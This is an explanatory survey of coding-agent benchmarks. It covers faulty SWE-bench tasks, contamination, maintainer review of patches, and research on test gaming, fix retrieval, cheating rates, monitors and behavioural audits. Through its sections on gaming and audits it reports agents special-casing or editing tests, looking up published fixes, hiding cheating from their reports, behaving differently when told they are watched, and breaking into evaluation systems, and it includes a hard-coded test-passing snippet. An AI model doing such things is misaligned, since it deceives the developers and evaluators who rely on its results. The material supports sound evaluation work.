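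At the time of the July audit, the best-scoring agent had passed 587 of the public Pro tasks, or 80.3%. The engineers considered only 482 tasks sound, so the agent must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken. For about 69 tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little, which makes those tasks easy to pass. That leaves at least 36 that the agent passed despite strict tests or missing or wrong instructions. It may have guessed well from the surrounding code, remembered the original fix, or found the fix in the project's history during the run. The engineers may also have judged some tasks too harshly.

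### How far the audits agree

OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people use. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may have made the February announcement because a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better than they are. The company also chose the 138 tasks based on where its own model failed. As Ganhotra points out, it published no labels for individual tasks after the July audit, so outsiders cannot check the count. But Verified was OpenAI's own benchmark, and the February report includes embarrassing evidence about the company's own model.

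People outside the company had already found similar faults in Pro. The day after OpenAI recommended it in February, an independent auditor posted the results of using Claude to review 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, and urged developers not to switch. One test, from a project called flipt, checked whether 3 "is not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4, and wrongly expected the result "false". Another person audited the full set and estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

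Lenient tests were the most common fault in the sample of 100. OpenAI's engineers named low test coverage as the main problem in only 9.4% of the benchmark, and its agents did so in 4.1%. A difference in methods may explain the gap. OpenAI's filter looked at records of failed attempts, which reveal correct patches that the tests rejected but not defective patches that passed.

Epoch's earlier estimate for Verified was much lower. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading agents had solved, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an error rate of about 6% for the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two agents had solved gave 10%. They judged strictly to get an upper limit, yet the 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty already make up 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI used more reviewers per task, and only one of them had to notice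 a fault. The audits leave little doubt that both benchmarks contain many faulty tasks, but the measured share depends on who judges them and how.

### Answers seen in training

Language models are trained on large collections of public text and code, which can include the projects in a benchmark and the fixes for them. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model may reproduce a fix that it could not have worked out.

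OpenAI first noticed the contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter of that name, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", which it had learned about from Django's later history. A model that has seen the fix can thus pass a task despite its unfair tests, which gives it an advantage over an equally capable model that hasn't.

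OpenAI looked for more cases by having GPT-5 question three models about every Verified task. GPT-5 knew the reference solution and had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce it. A separate model rated how much each answer revealed, another checked that GPT-5 had not disclosed too much, and researchers read the strongest examples. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix from a fragment of one issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix, including line numbers, from the task's ID alone.

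These transcripts are strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks. They don't show how many points this added to any score, because a model may remember a fix that it could also have written unaided. One way to estimate the effect is to compare familiar problems with unfamiliar ones. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the HumanEval and MBPP problems most similar to training data and those least similar. But familiar problems may also be easier, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

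Deng and colleagues tried to keep Pro out of training data by choosing public projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. They expected AI companies to avoid such code for legal reasons, but the code is still on the public web and companies can copy it despite the licence. In February OpenAI found some contamination on Pro, though it was rarer and milder than on Verified. According to Ganhotra, by April OpenAI had added a note about evidence of memorisation beside the Pro score in its GPT-5.5 announcement, and Anthropic had put a similar footnote under its scores for Claude Opus 4.7.

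Private code offers a stronger check. GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, solved 41.8% of the public Pro tasks and 15.7% of the private tasks from startups, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. Contamination would produce such a gap, but Deng and colleagues attribute it to the private code being harder. The way they ran the agents may also affect the scores, since the first version of their paper gave GPT-5 only 23.3% on the public set.

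### From passing tests to mergeable work

Even with fair tasks, unseen answers and accurate tests, a maintainer may refuse a patch that passes. The patch might duplicate existing code, ignore the project's conventions, or be so verbose that nobody wants to maintain it. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, compared test results with reviewers' judgements of whether each patch could be merged without substantial extra work. The reviewers looked for faults such as missing functions, thin tests, poor documentation and bad formatting. The study covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the patches.

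In March 2026 the same organisation published a larger study, in which four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests by five models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without being told which pull requests came from people.

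The projects had merged all 47 human patches years before, but maintainers accepted only 68% of them in the study. Reviewers differ, and a project's standards change. The researchers therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge an agent's patches for 34% of the tasks, its normalised score is 34/68, or 50%, meaning it did half as well as the human patches. The researchers counted any patch that failed the tests as refused by the maintainers.

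On this scale, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points below the benchmark's. Without the correction for noisy reviewing, the gap was about 35 points. Even with the correction, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The normalisation assumes that whatever led maintainers to refuse good human patches affected the agents' patches equally. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. An agent's 34% would normalise to 63% with the lower baseline and 43% with the higher one. The researchers' error margins don't include this uncertainty.

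The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons. Some patches didn't fix the problem, and some fixed it but broke other code. The tests had wrongly accepted both kinds. Other patches worked but were poorly written, which the tests don't measure. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the main improvement was that patches that would once have failed the tests now passed, and maintainers rejected them only for quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

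The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and would have merged a patch for only one task. This suggests that the tests seldom fail sound patches. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, which found strict or underspecified tasks throughout the hard part of the benchmark. The samples differ, and the maintainers' three projects did not include Django or sympy. The maintainers also turned down a third of the human patches, so they will have turned down some sound patches that the tests wrongly failed, and one task in 27 is probably an underestimate.

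The study does not estimate what agents could do under normal working conditions. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which a human contributor would usually get. Better instructions about a project's style might have prevented many of the refusals. The maintainers reviewed patches for old issues without continuous integration, and may have recognised some of the human patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. Subtracting 24 points from the score of an agent that reaches 80% today would be a guess, because newer models may write tidier code and the gap may differ at higher scores. The researchers found weak evidence that scores based on maintainers' decisions were rising more slowly than benchmark scores, but it disappeared when they included only the best models of their time.

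### Benchmarks in use now

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped Pro before OpenAI's July audit because some models had copied fixes from the projects' histories. It switched to DeepSWE, whose makers wrote both the tasks and the tests from scratch. A model cannot have memorised a fix that did not exist when its training ended, though this protection weakens once the tasks are public. Tests written from scratch can still miss defects, as TestJack's results on DeepSWE showed.

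ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, uses almost no written requests. The agent receives a finished program that it can run but not read, along with the user documentation, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes the 200 tasks, which range from small utilities to the database SQLite. The agent has six hours and no access to the internet or the project's source code and history. The tests check only the program's behaviour, so the agent can name its functions as it likes. When the documentation is unclear, the agent can run the original program to see what it does.

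An AI agent wrote the ProgramBench tests, and a task counts as resolved only if every test passes. A program that passes 999 of 1,000 tests therefore scores the same on this measure as one that doesn't start. A commenter on *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* objects to this rule and asks how people would do, since a score of zero means little if they would get zero too. Vetto has published its own set of 50 tasks with extra checks for duplicated tests, unfair requirements and ways to cheat. It concedes that models may have seen some of the programs' source code in training.

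LiveCodeBench deals with contamination by adding new problems over time and recording when each was published, so researchers can test a model on problems published after its training data ends. But the problems are self-contained, so an agent that does well on them may still struggle to navigate a large repository.

Companies also report scores on private benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for the previous model, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses its own CursorBench. Keeping tasks private makes leaks less likely, but Ganhotra objects that no one outside these companies can check the results. He wants every published score to come with an audit trail that shows what reviewers removed, which unstated requirements the tests assume, and how the makers checked for leaks. He also wants a second score on any cleaner subset.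 For Pro, that subset could be the 482 public tasks that OpenAI's engineers did not count as broken, if the company released the labels.

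## Passing the tests without doing the task

Test gaming means making the tests pass without doing what the task asks. It is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the grader's designers did not intend. An agent can edit a test, or write code that recognises a test's input and returns the expected answer. It can also look for the original fix in the project's history, which is possibly how some agents passed SWE-bench Pro tasks that engineers considered broken.

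For the date parser, the crudest version would be this:

```
def parse_date(text):
    if text == "31/12/2025":
        return date(2025, 12, 31)
    month, day, year = text.split("/")
    return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))
```

The tests for 12/31/2025 and 31/12/2025 both pass, but nearly every other date from Spain still crashes the program or comes out wrong. The patch that guesses the order of day and month also passes the tests and is also defective, but it looks like an honest mistake because it helps customers as well as passing the tests. It reads 233 days of the year correctly, and the tests cover almost none of them.

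A shortcut is legitimate if it saves work and still does the task, as when an agent calls a date library the project already uses. An agent also isn't gaming the tests when it picks a sensible reading of an underspecified task and a hidden test requires a different one.

These distinctions seem to depend on what the agent intended, which nobody can observe. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) avoids this problem in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* by defining cheating in terms of actions. An agent cheats if it takes an action that the rules forbid, or that is out of scope, to reach a goal by a route the task should not permit. The label does not imply deceit, so a reviewer can decide whether it applies from the instructions and the trajectory.

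### Hard cases

A branch for a single input is sometimes right. If a supplier's old system sends 00/00/0000 to mean "no date", the parser has to recognise it. The branch for 31/12/2025 is gaming because the test is the only reason for it.

Editing a test can also be right if the test is faulty. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a test that required an object and its copy to hold different versions of a Python class. Python keeps only one version, so Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the test's condition and explained why. Its reasoning was sound, and many developers would have done the same. But the edit was still a violation, because the instructions had forbidden changes to the tests and told the agent to stop if it found a faulty one.

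When an agent has not been told to leave the tests alone, the main question is whether it admits to editing them. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave a small model tasks with contradictory tests and did not forbid editing them. In 9 of 12 runs, the model edited the contradictory test and declared the work done, and all nine reports mentioned the edit. A count based only on the model's actions would have recorded nine false claims. If the reports had not mentioned the edits, the developer would have assumed that the original tests passed.

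Finding a published fix is the hardest case to judge, because whether it counts as cheating depends on what the result is for. A maintainer may be glad to learn that somebody has already fixed her bug in a newer version. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) allows that retrieving a published solution can serve an ordinary request, and counts it as cheating only when the assignment implies independent work. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) bases the judgment on what the agent is searching for. It treats listing the project's full history as routine, even if later changes show up in the list, but counts searching that history for the fix as cheating. It also treats a fix remembered from training as honest work, which is fair to the agent, although a remembered fix inflates a benchmark score just as a retrieved one does.

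### Why training produces test gaming

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a training program adjusts it to make the successful attempts more likely. For coding tasks, success usually means that the tests pass. The adjustment depends only on that result, so it strengthens whatever led to the pass, whether that was a sound fix or a special case written for the tests.

Let *g* be the share of attempts that game the tests, *s* the chance that such an attempt passes, and *h* the chance that an honest attempt passes. The share of rewarded attempts that gamed the tests is

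*g·s* / (*g·s* + (1 − *g*)*h*).

Suppose a model games the tests in 1% of its attempts, and 90% of those attempts pass. If honest attempts pass half the time, gaming makes up less than 2% of the rewarded attempts. If honest attempts pass only 1% of the time, gaming makes up 48%. Real training changes a model much more gradually than these percentages might suggest, but it pushes the model towards gaming whenever gaming passes more often than honest work. Hard tasks are therefore the most likely to teach gaming, and developers look for hard tasks because a model learns little from tasks it always solves.

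A fixed grader also has the same gaps every time. A reviewer who has seen the special case once can try another date next time, but an unchanged test suite will accept that special case on every attempt. Rewards from people have other weaknesses.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, in coding environments that rewarded exploits. The training raised its pass rate from 3% to 38% on separate programming problems whose tests no honest solution can pass. Copies of the model first trained to follow a written set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations, also learned to game the tests. Continuing to reward these copies for following the rules during the exploit training did not reduce the gaming.

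### Tests that contradict the task

The impossible problems in that experiment came from ImpossibleBench. Measuring test gaming is usually slow because someone has to decide for each patch whether it passed by doing the task. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by changing the tests to contradict the task.

There were two kinds of change to the tests. Suppose the task is to read 31/12/2025 as 31 December. A one-off change makes the test expect 30 December instead. A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds a second one that expects 30 December, so no ordinary function can pass both.

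Claude Sonnet 4 made these changes to the tests of 103 hard LiveCodeBench problems and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any changed test that still passed on the reference solution or on the unpatched code. The agents could read and edit the tests, and on the LiveCodeBench problems they could submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures. The researchers told them not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task, so the share of tasks an agent passes is its cheating rate.

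GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. The rates were much lower on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off problems. Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including special cases, objects that count as equal to anything, and functions that count their calls and return a different answer the second time.

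The wording of the instructions made a large difference on LiveCodeBench. With no mention of faulty tests in the instructions, GPT-5 passed as many as 92% of the conflicting problems, compared with 1% under the strict instructions. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

Phan and colleagues object that an agent facing an obvious contradiction may reasonably conclude that the assignment is broken and openly repair it. This is a good objection to the highest rates, especially since the loosest instructions were to pass all the tests. It is weaker against the 54%, because those instructions covered what to do about a faulty test. The design also has a small flaw. A few patches still passed when the researchers hid the tests, mostly because their code was general enough to accept unexpected answers.

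### The same design on newer models

Ghosh repeated the LiveCodeBench half of ImpossibleBench with three Claude models from 2026. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 one-off problems (43%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90, and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. None passed a conflicting problem. Every passing solution contained a special case. Ghosh allowed three submissions and used different tools, so the rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2025.

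Agents sometimes cheat before any honest attempt has failed. In Ghosh's study, 16 of 55 cheating runs had the special case in the first version of the code, before the agent had run any tests. The agents could read the tests from the start, and they often wrote code to fit the contradictory line as soon as they had read it. A longer series of failures did not make cheating noticeably more likely. Zhong and colleagues, however, found slightly more cheating when agents could submit repeatedly (38% compared with 33%).

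CheatBench gives agents a realistic chance to succeed without cheating. In its software category, the agent must fix a bug in a repository whose history contains the answer, and searching for that answer counts as cheating. The share of tasks on which agents cheated this way ranged from 0% for Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol to 68% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 50% and Kimi K3 at 53%. Phan and colleagues note that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planned.

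### Looking up the fix

Cursor measured how much this kind of searching had raised scores on SWE-bench Pro and reported the results in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026). An AI auditor read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without knowing which had passed. It found that the agent had looked up the merged fix or the corrected file on the web in 57% of them and had taken the fix from the project's history in 9%. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs.

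Cursor then reran the benchmark after replacing each project's history with a single starting version and blocking all network access except to package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point.

The 63% and the 14-point drop measure different things. If Opus 4.8 could have solved those tasks only by retrieving the fix, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It apparently solved about three quarters of them another way, though perhaps sometimes from memory. Some of the drop may also come from losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading a library's documentation.

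Closing these routes also changes how much newer models seem to have improved. With open access, Opus 4.8 scored about 15 points more than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar set of tasks in several programming languages. The lead shrank to 6 points when Cursor closed that access.

Cursor competes with Anthropic and promotes its own private benchmark, so it has reasons to publish this result. But it also reported that its own model had the largest drop on Pro. Jain doesn't say how often the auditor was wrong. The size of the drop also depends on the instructions, since telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to retrieve fixes. Cursor also used copies of the tasks from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed later history from them.

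Gui tested what agents do when there is no answer to find, using 20 hard tasks from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The agents had no network access and no trace of later changes. Nearly every model still searched for the answer at some point, first in the project's history and then elsewhere on the machine. Some of these searches may have been ordinary work. Gui puts looking through installed packages and libraries in the most serious category, but several tasks involve missing headers or libraries, which an engineer would look for in the same places.

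Gui's models searched more on harder tasks, but Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. Every task in their benchmark is impossible, so agents have no better chance of solving the easy ones honestly. They suggest that a complicated project takes longer to understand, even for an agent that cheats.

### One evaluation, three results

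When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had to decide how to treat runs in which the model cheated. METR wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model completes it half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

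METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
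| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tests' reliable range |

A smaller example shows why the results differ so much. Suppose an agent tries ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if the cheating runs count as failures, 40% if the evaluator discards them, and 70% if they count as successes. Counting them as failures assumes that the agent could not have done any of the five tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it could have done them all. Discarding them assumes that the five tasks were typical, which is doubtful if agents cheat more when honest work is difficult. Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model.

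METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the general trend. Rerunning the tasks with the loopholes closed, as Cursor did, would replace the assumption with a measurement, provided someone can find and close them all.

### Remedies and their costs

Hiding the tests is the most direct remedy. In ImpossibleBench, this reduced cheating to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks because they could no longer see what the tests required. A developer can also show the agent some tests and hide others. Ghosh ran the hidden tests on a copy of the files after the agent's session had ended, so the agent couldn't read or interfere with the tests.

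Making the tests read-only prevented agents from changing them and kept performance on the original tasks high. It helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it did not stop agents from writing code that special-cases the tests. It would also prevent an agent from correcting a test that is wrong. In ordinary work, the developer could let the agent propose test changes for a person to approve separately.

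Closed environments make fixes harder to retrieve, but they also remove documentation and history that a programmer would normally use. They are also hard to seal completely. CAIS hides the project's history on SWE-bench Pro and blocks GitHub's addresses, but warns that this may not cover everything. Poolside, which trains coding models, reports in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that it found its own model taking solutions from project histories. After blocking this, the company found other kinds of gaming, some of which it could not prevent by repairing the benchmark.

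Ghosh reduced cheating by adding one sentence to Sonnet 5.5's instructions. Without it, the model had passed 22 of 60 one-off problems by cheating. That number fell to 8 with a statement that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, to 6 with "This session is recorded", and to 1 with a plain instruction not to special-case tests. Performance on 30 ordinary problems hardly changed. In another run, Ghosh falsely told the model that one of its tools was unrecorded, and it didn't use that tool to write any of its four cheating solutions.

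These results come from one model on short problems. In CheatBench, instructions such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating but didn't reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work. Adding a prohibition also changes what an evaluation measures, because users in ordinary work rarely list everything an agent must not do.

Inspecting the trajectory can reveal gaming that leaves no trace in the patch. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet disabled the impossible test, ran the tests, then restored the original. People don't have time to read every trajectory, and AI monitors miss more cheating on larger tasks. In ImpossibleBench, they caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. One monitor accepted an agent's claim that it had followed a faulty test for "backward compatibility". AISI found that models often cheated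 without mentioning it in their visible reasoning, so reading that reasoning doesn't solve the problem.

Giving agents an honest way to report failure also helps. Zhong and colleagues told agents they could end the task by flagging it for a person. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Performance on the original tasks dropped slightly, and a person has to deal with each flag.

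A developer can also ask the agent to report on its work when it finishes. When Ghosh did this, the agent disclosed the special case in all 55 runs where it cheated. Without the question, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of 52. Asking worked less well in AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, where models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. A special case in a short function is easy to identify, but an agent may misunderstand which systems a security task allows it to touch. Asking is easy enough to do every time, but a report that mentions no cheating is weak evidence that none occurred.

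### Whether test gaming spreads

Some researchers suspect that rewarding a model for gaming tests also makes it more likely to misbehave in unrelated ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports this by independently replicating an earlier finding. Models that learned to exploit a training environment did worse on tests of other misconduct, averaged over four or five training runs per condition. Training in environments without the loophole reduced the effect, as did inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the exploit is allowed, so that using it isn't disobedience. Training the model beforehand on invented documents meant to do the same thing did not work.

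In the experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, the model learned to game short programming problems, but its rate of gaming rose only slightly on the SWE-bench tasks and on written exercises with exploitable grading rules. If gaming learned on code hardly carries over to other code, it may not carry over far beyond code. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies how reward hacking emerges in a simple coding environment, calls it an open question whether the behavior spreads to other domains.

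The results from CheatBench are also mixed. GPT-6 Sol never searched for the known fix in the software tasks, yet it cheated on 90% or more of the tasks in mathematics, creative writing and protein design. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest cheating rate in software and never cheated at board games. These results don't rule out cheating spreading from one kind of task to another during training, because a developer may have trained a model specifically not to search project histories.

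The same gaming can also do harm outside a benchmark. AISI once gave a model a cybersecurity task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. Phan and colleagues note that reward gaming was also one reason OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

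After security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic promised to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour. It says that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance, and that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

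## Behavioural audits of coding agents

A coding agent can mislead or harm the people who rely on it even when its patch looks fine, for example by gaming the tests. A behavioural audit measures how often an agent does such things, either in designed situations or in its real sessions.

An auditor who wants to know how often a coding agent misbehaves chooses the test situations beforehand, then uses the share of runs with misbehaviour to estimate the rate in similar work. A capability benchmark measures whether the agent can do a task and usually scores only the finished patch, so an agent that fixes a bug and then falsely claims to have run every test can still get full marks on SWE-bench. Red-teaming does look for bad behaviour, but a red-teamer keeps changing the input until something goes wrong. One success is enough to report, and the share of attempts that succeed depends largely on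 the red-teamer's skill.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose the developer of the invoicing program wants to know whether her agent reports failing tests truthfully. She first needs a definition precise enough to count cases. She defines a false report as one where the agent's final summary states or implies that a test passed, although the test failed on its last run or never ran.

She then settles the awkward cases before she has seen any runs, because afterwards it would be tempting to settle them in the agent's favour. The summary might say that the date tests pass, which is true, and leave out a failure elsewhere that the agent saw. The agent might also misread the output and report a pass in good faith. She counts the misreading as a false claim, since nobody can observe good faith and the customer's invoice is wrong either way. She ends up with four labels:

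- *False claim*: the summary states or implies a pass that the record contradicts.
- *Omission*: the summary is accurate as far as it goes but leaves out a failure that the agent saw.
- *Truthful*: the summary reports the failure.
- *No opportunity*: the agent never saw the failure and claimed nothing about the tests.

The rate of false claims should include only runs that gave the agent an opportunity to make one. If 100 of 300 runs gave no opportunity, 10 false claims in the remaining 200 make a rate of 5%.

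Next she needs a repository with a failure the agent can't repair. She copies the invoicing program and blocks access to the exchange-rate server that one of its currency tests needs. She again asks the agent to fix the crash on European dates, and the project's instructions require it to run the full test suite before it finishes. The agent can easily complete the task honestly by fixing the crash and reporting that the currency test failed.

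She also makes two variants. In the first, the server works and every test can pass, so a claim of full success is usually true and most of the judge's flags will be false alarms. In the second, the server is still cut off, but the request ends with "I need everything green before the release at five." Only that sentence differs from the original, so comparing this variant with the original shows the effect of the pressure, as in the field experiments on discrimination.

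She runs each variant many times, always with a fresh copy of the files and the same versions of the model and harness. But 300 runs with the same broken server would teach her little about how the agent handles tests that time out or fail at random, even if she learned a lot about how it handles broken servers. Ten runs in each of thirty different situations would usually be better evidence about the agent's honesty in general.

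The harness records every command and its output, so a script can do part of the judging by finding the last result of each test. A reader, usually a second language model, has to decide what the agent's summary implies. The model receives the definition of the behaviour, the test results, and the summary. The auditor asks it to quote the sentence behind each verdict, which makes its mistakes easier to spot.

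Finally, two developers label a random sample of the runs without seeing the judge's labels. The sample has to include runs that the judge passed, because reading only the flagged ones would reveal false alarms but not missed cases. If the developers often disagree, the definition needs more work before their labels can be used to assess the judge.

### What else to audit

The same procedure works for other behaviours, although the evidence lies in different places.

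- A scope violation is an action beyond what the user asked for or permitted. An agent that finds a production password in a settings file and uses it to reach the exchange-rate server has committed one, even if the test then passes. The auditor has to write down the permissions in advance, or every judgement turns into an argument about what the user would have wanted.
- A false claim of completion covers the whole task, where the example above covers only tests. The agent might say that it has updated every place that calls `parse_date` when it has changed one of three.
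- Destructive commands delete or overwrite something that the user would want to keep, such as uncommitted work or a database. The auditor can count these from the command log with little need for a judge, but must give the agent something worth deleting.
- A hidden failure is an error that the agent conceals in the code or leaves out of its report. For example, the new parser might catch every error and return today's date, so that nothing ever crashes and some invoices are silently wrong.
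- Endorsing a defective change is a fault of agents that review code. The auditor shows the agent a patch with a known defect, lets it object, and then has the user insist that the patch is fine. A good audit also includes sound patches that the user criticises, since an agent that never changes its mind is no use either.

### How many runs, and how much a flag is worth

Suppose the developer runs her audit 300 times and finds no false claims. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. She can reasonably rule out any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/*n* (the rule of three), which is 1% for 300 runs. If her team starts 2,000 agent sessions a month that resemble the audit, the agent could still make 20 false claims a month despite making none in the audit.

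An imperfect judge's flags are less reliable when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an agent makes false claims in 1% of runs, and the judge catches 90% of those runs but also flags 2% of the clean ones. In 1,000 runs, it would flag 9 of the 10 with false claims and about 20 of the 990 clean ones, so only about 31% of its flags would be right. It would flag 2.9% of runs, nearly three times the true rate of false claims. If the agent made false claims in 30% of runs, 95% of the same judge's flags would be right.

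She can correct for known errors. If the judge catches a share *s* of the bad runs and flags a share *f* of the clean ones, then

true rate = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Here that gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), which is 1%. But the answer is very sensitive to *f*. A false alarm rate of 1.5% would give a true rate of 1.6%, while a false alarm rate of 2.5% would give 0.4%. To measure *f* to within half a percentage point, people would have to label about 3,000 clean runs. Having them read the 29 flagged runs and throw out the false alarms would take much less work. She would then only need to account for the misses. She can estimate these by adding false claims to some truthful summaries and counting how many the judge catches, though planted claims may be easier to catch than natural ones.

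Comparing two versions of an agent takes even more runs. An 80% chance of detecting that the rate has doubled from 1% to 2% requires about 2,300 runs of each version, even with a perfect judge.

### Automated auditors

Writing test situations by hand is slow, and developers can only write the ones they think of. An automated auditor is a language model that writes them instead. Anthropic released Petri, a widely used automated auditor, in October 2025. Its first trial used 111 short instructions on 14 models and drew out behaviours such as deceiving users and undermining oversight (Anthropic, *Petri*, 2025).

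Petri uses three models: an auditor, a target and a judge. The person running it writes a seed instruction, a plain description of a behaviour and a setting. The auditor turns this into a scenario and simulates everything the target, the model under test, interacts with. The auditor writes the user's messages, the target's standing instructions and the results of the target's tool calls. When the target runs the test suite, no tests take place, and the auditor writes a result such as "1 failed, 41 passed". The auditor can also go back to an earlier point and try a different approach. At the end, the judge reads the transcript and scores it, normally from 1 to 10.

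With Petri, researchers can try a new idea in an afternoon, without building a repository. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. When Anthropic announced the tool, it cautioned that reducing behaviour to numbers is "inherently reductive" and said it expects users to refine the measures.

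A typical seed tells the auditor to try to elicit the behaviour, so the audit is partly a red-teaming exercise. A low score may mean that the target behaves well, or that the auditor never gave it a real opportunity to misbehave, a problem that doesn't arise with a fixed repository.

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested how much the scores depend on what the auditor has read. They used Petri on simulated coding tasks, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors and Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as targets. They tested for three behaviours. In one, which was close to the developer's example, an agent whose work fails the project's checks makes them report success without doing the work.

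In one condition the auditor had only the seed and Petri's usual instructions. In another it could also look through a real codebase, pgspot, a tool that checks database scripts for security problems. In a third it could read transcripts of the target attempting the impossible problems from ImpossibleBench, along with the abstract of that paper. Each auditor made 20 audits of each target per condition, and three other models scored them. The average scores for reward hacking were:

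| Auditor and target | Seed only | Real codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

Grok 4.5 thus appears almost perfectly honest or almost always dishonest, depending on the auditor and its reading material. The target itself didn't change.

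When Slater and colleagues gave the auditors the abstract but no transcripts, the scores rose almost as much. The abstract mentions creating tests that contradict the task, so the auditors probably learned from it how to build a good trap. Knowing the particular target added little. When the seeds described the same behaviour in different words, the transcripts and abstract had no clear effect, but giving the auditors codebases still lowered the scores in three of the four pairs.

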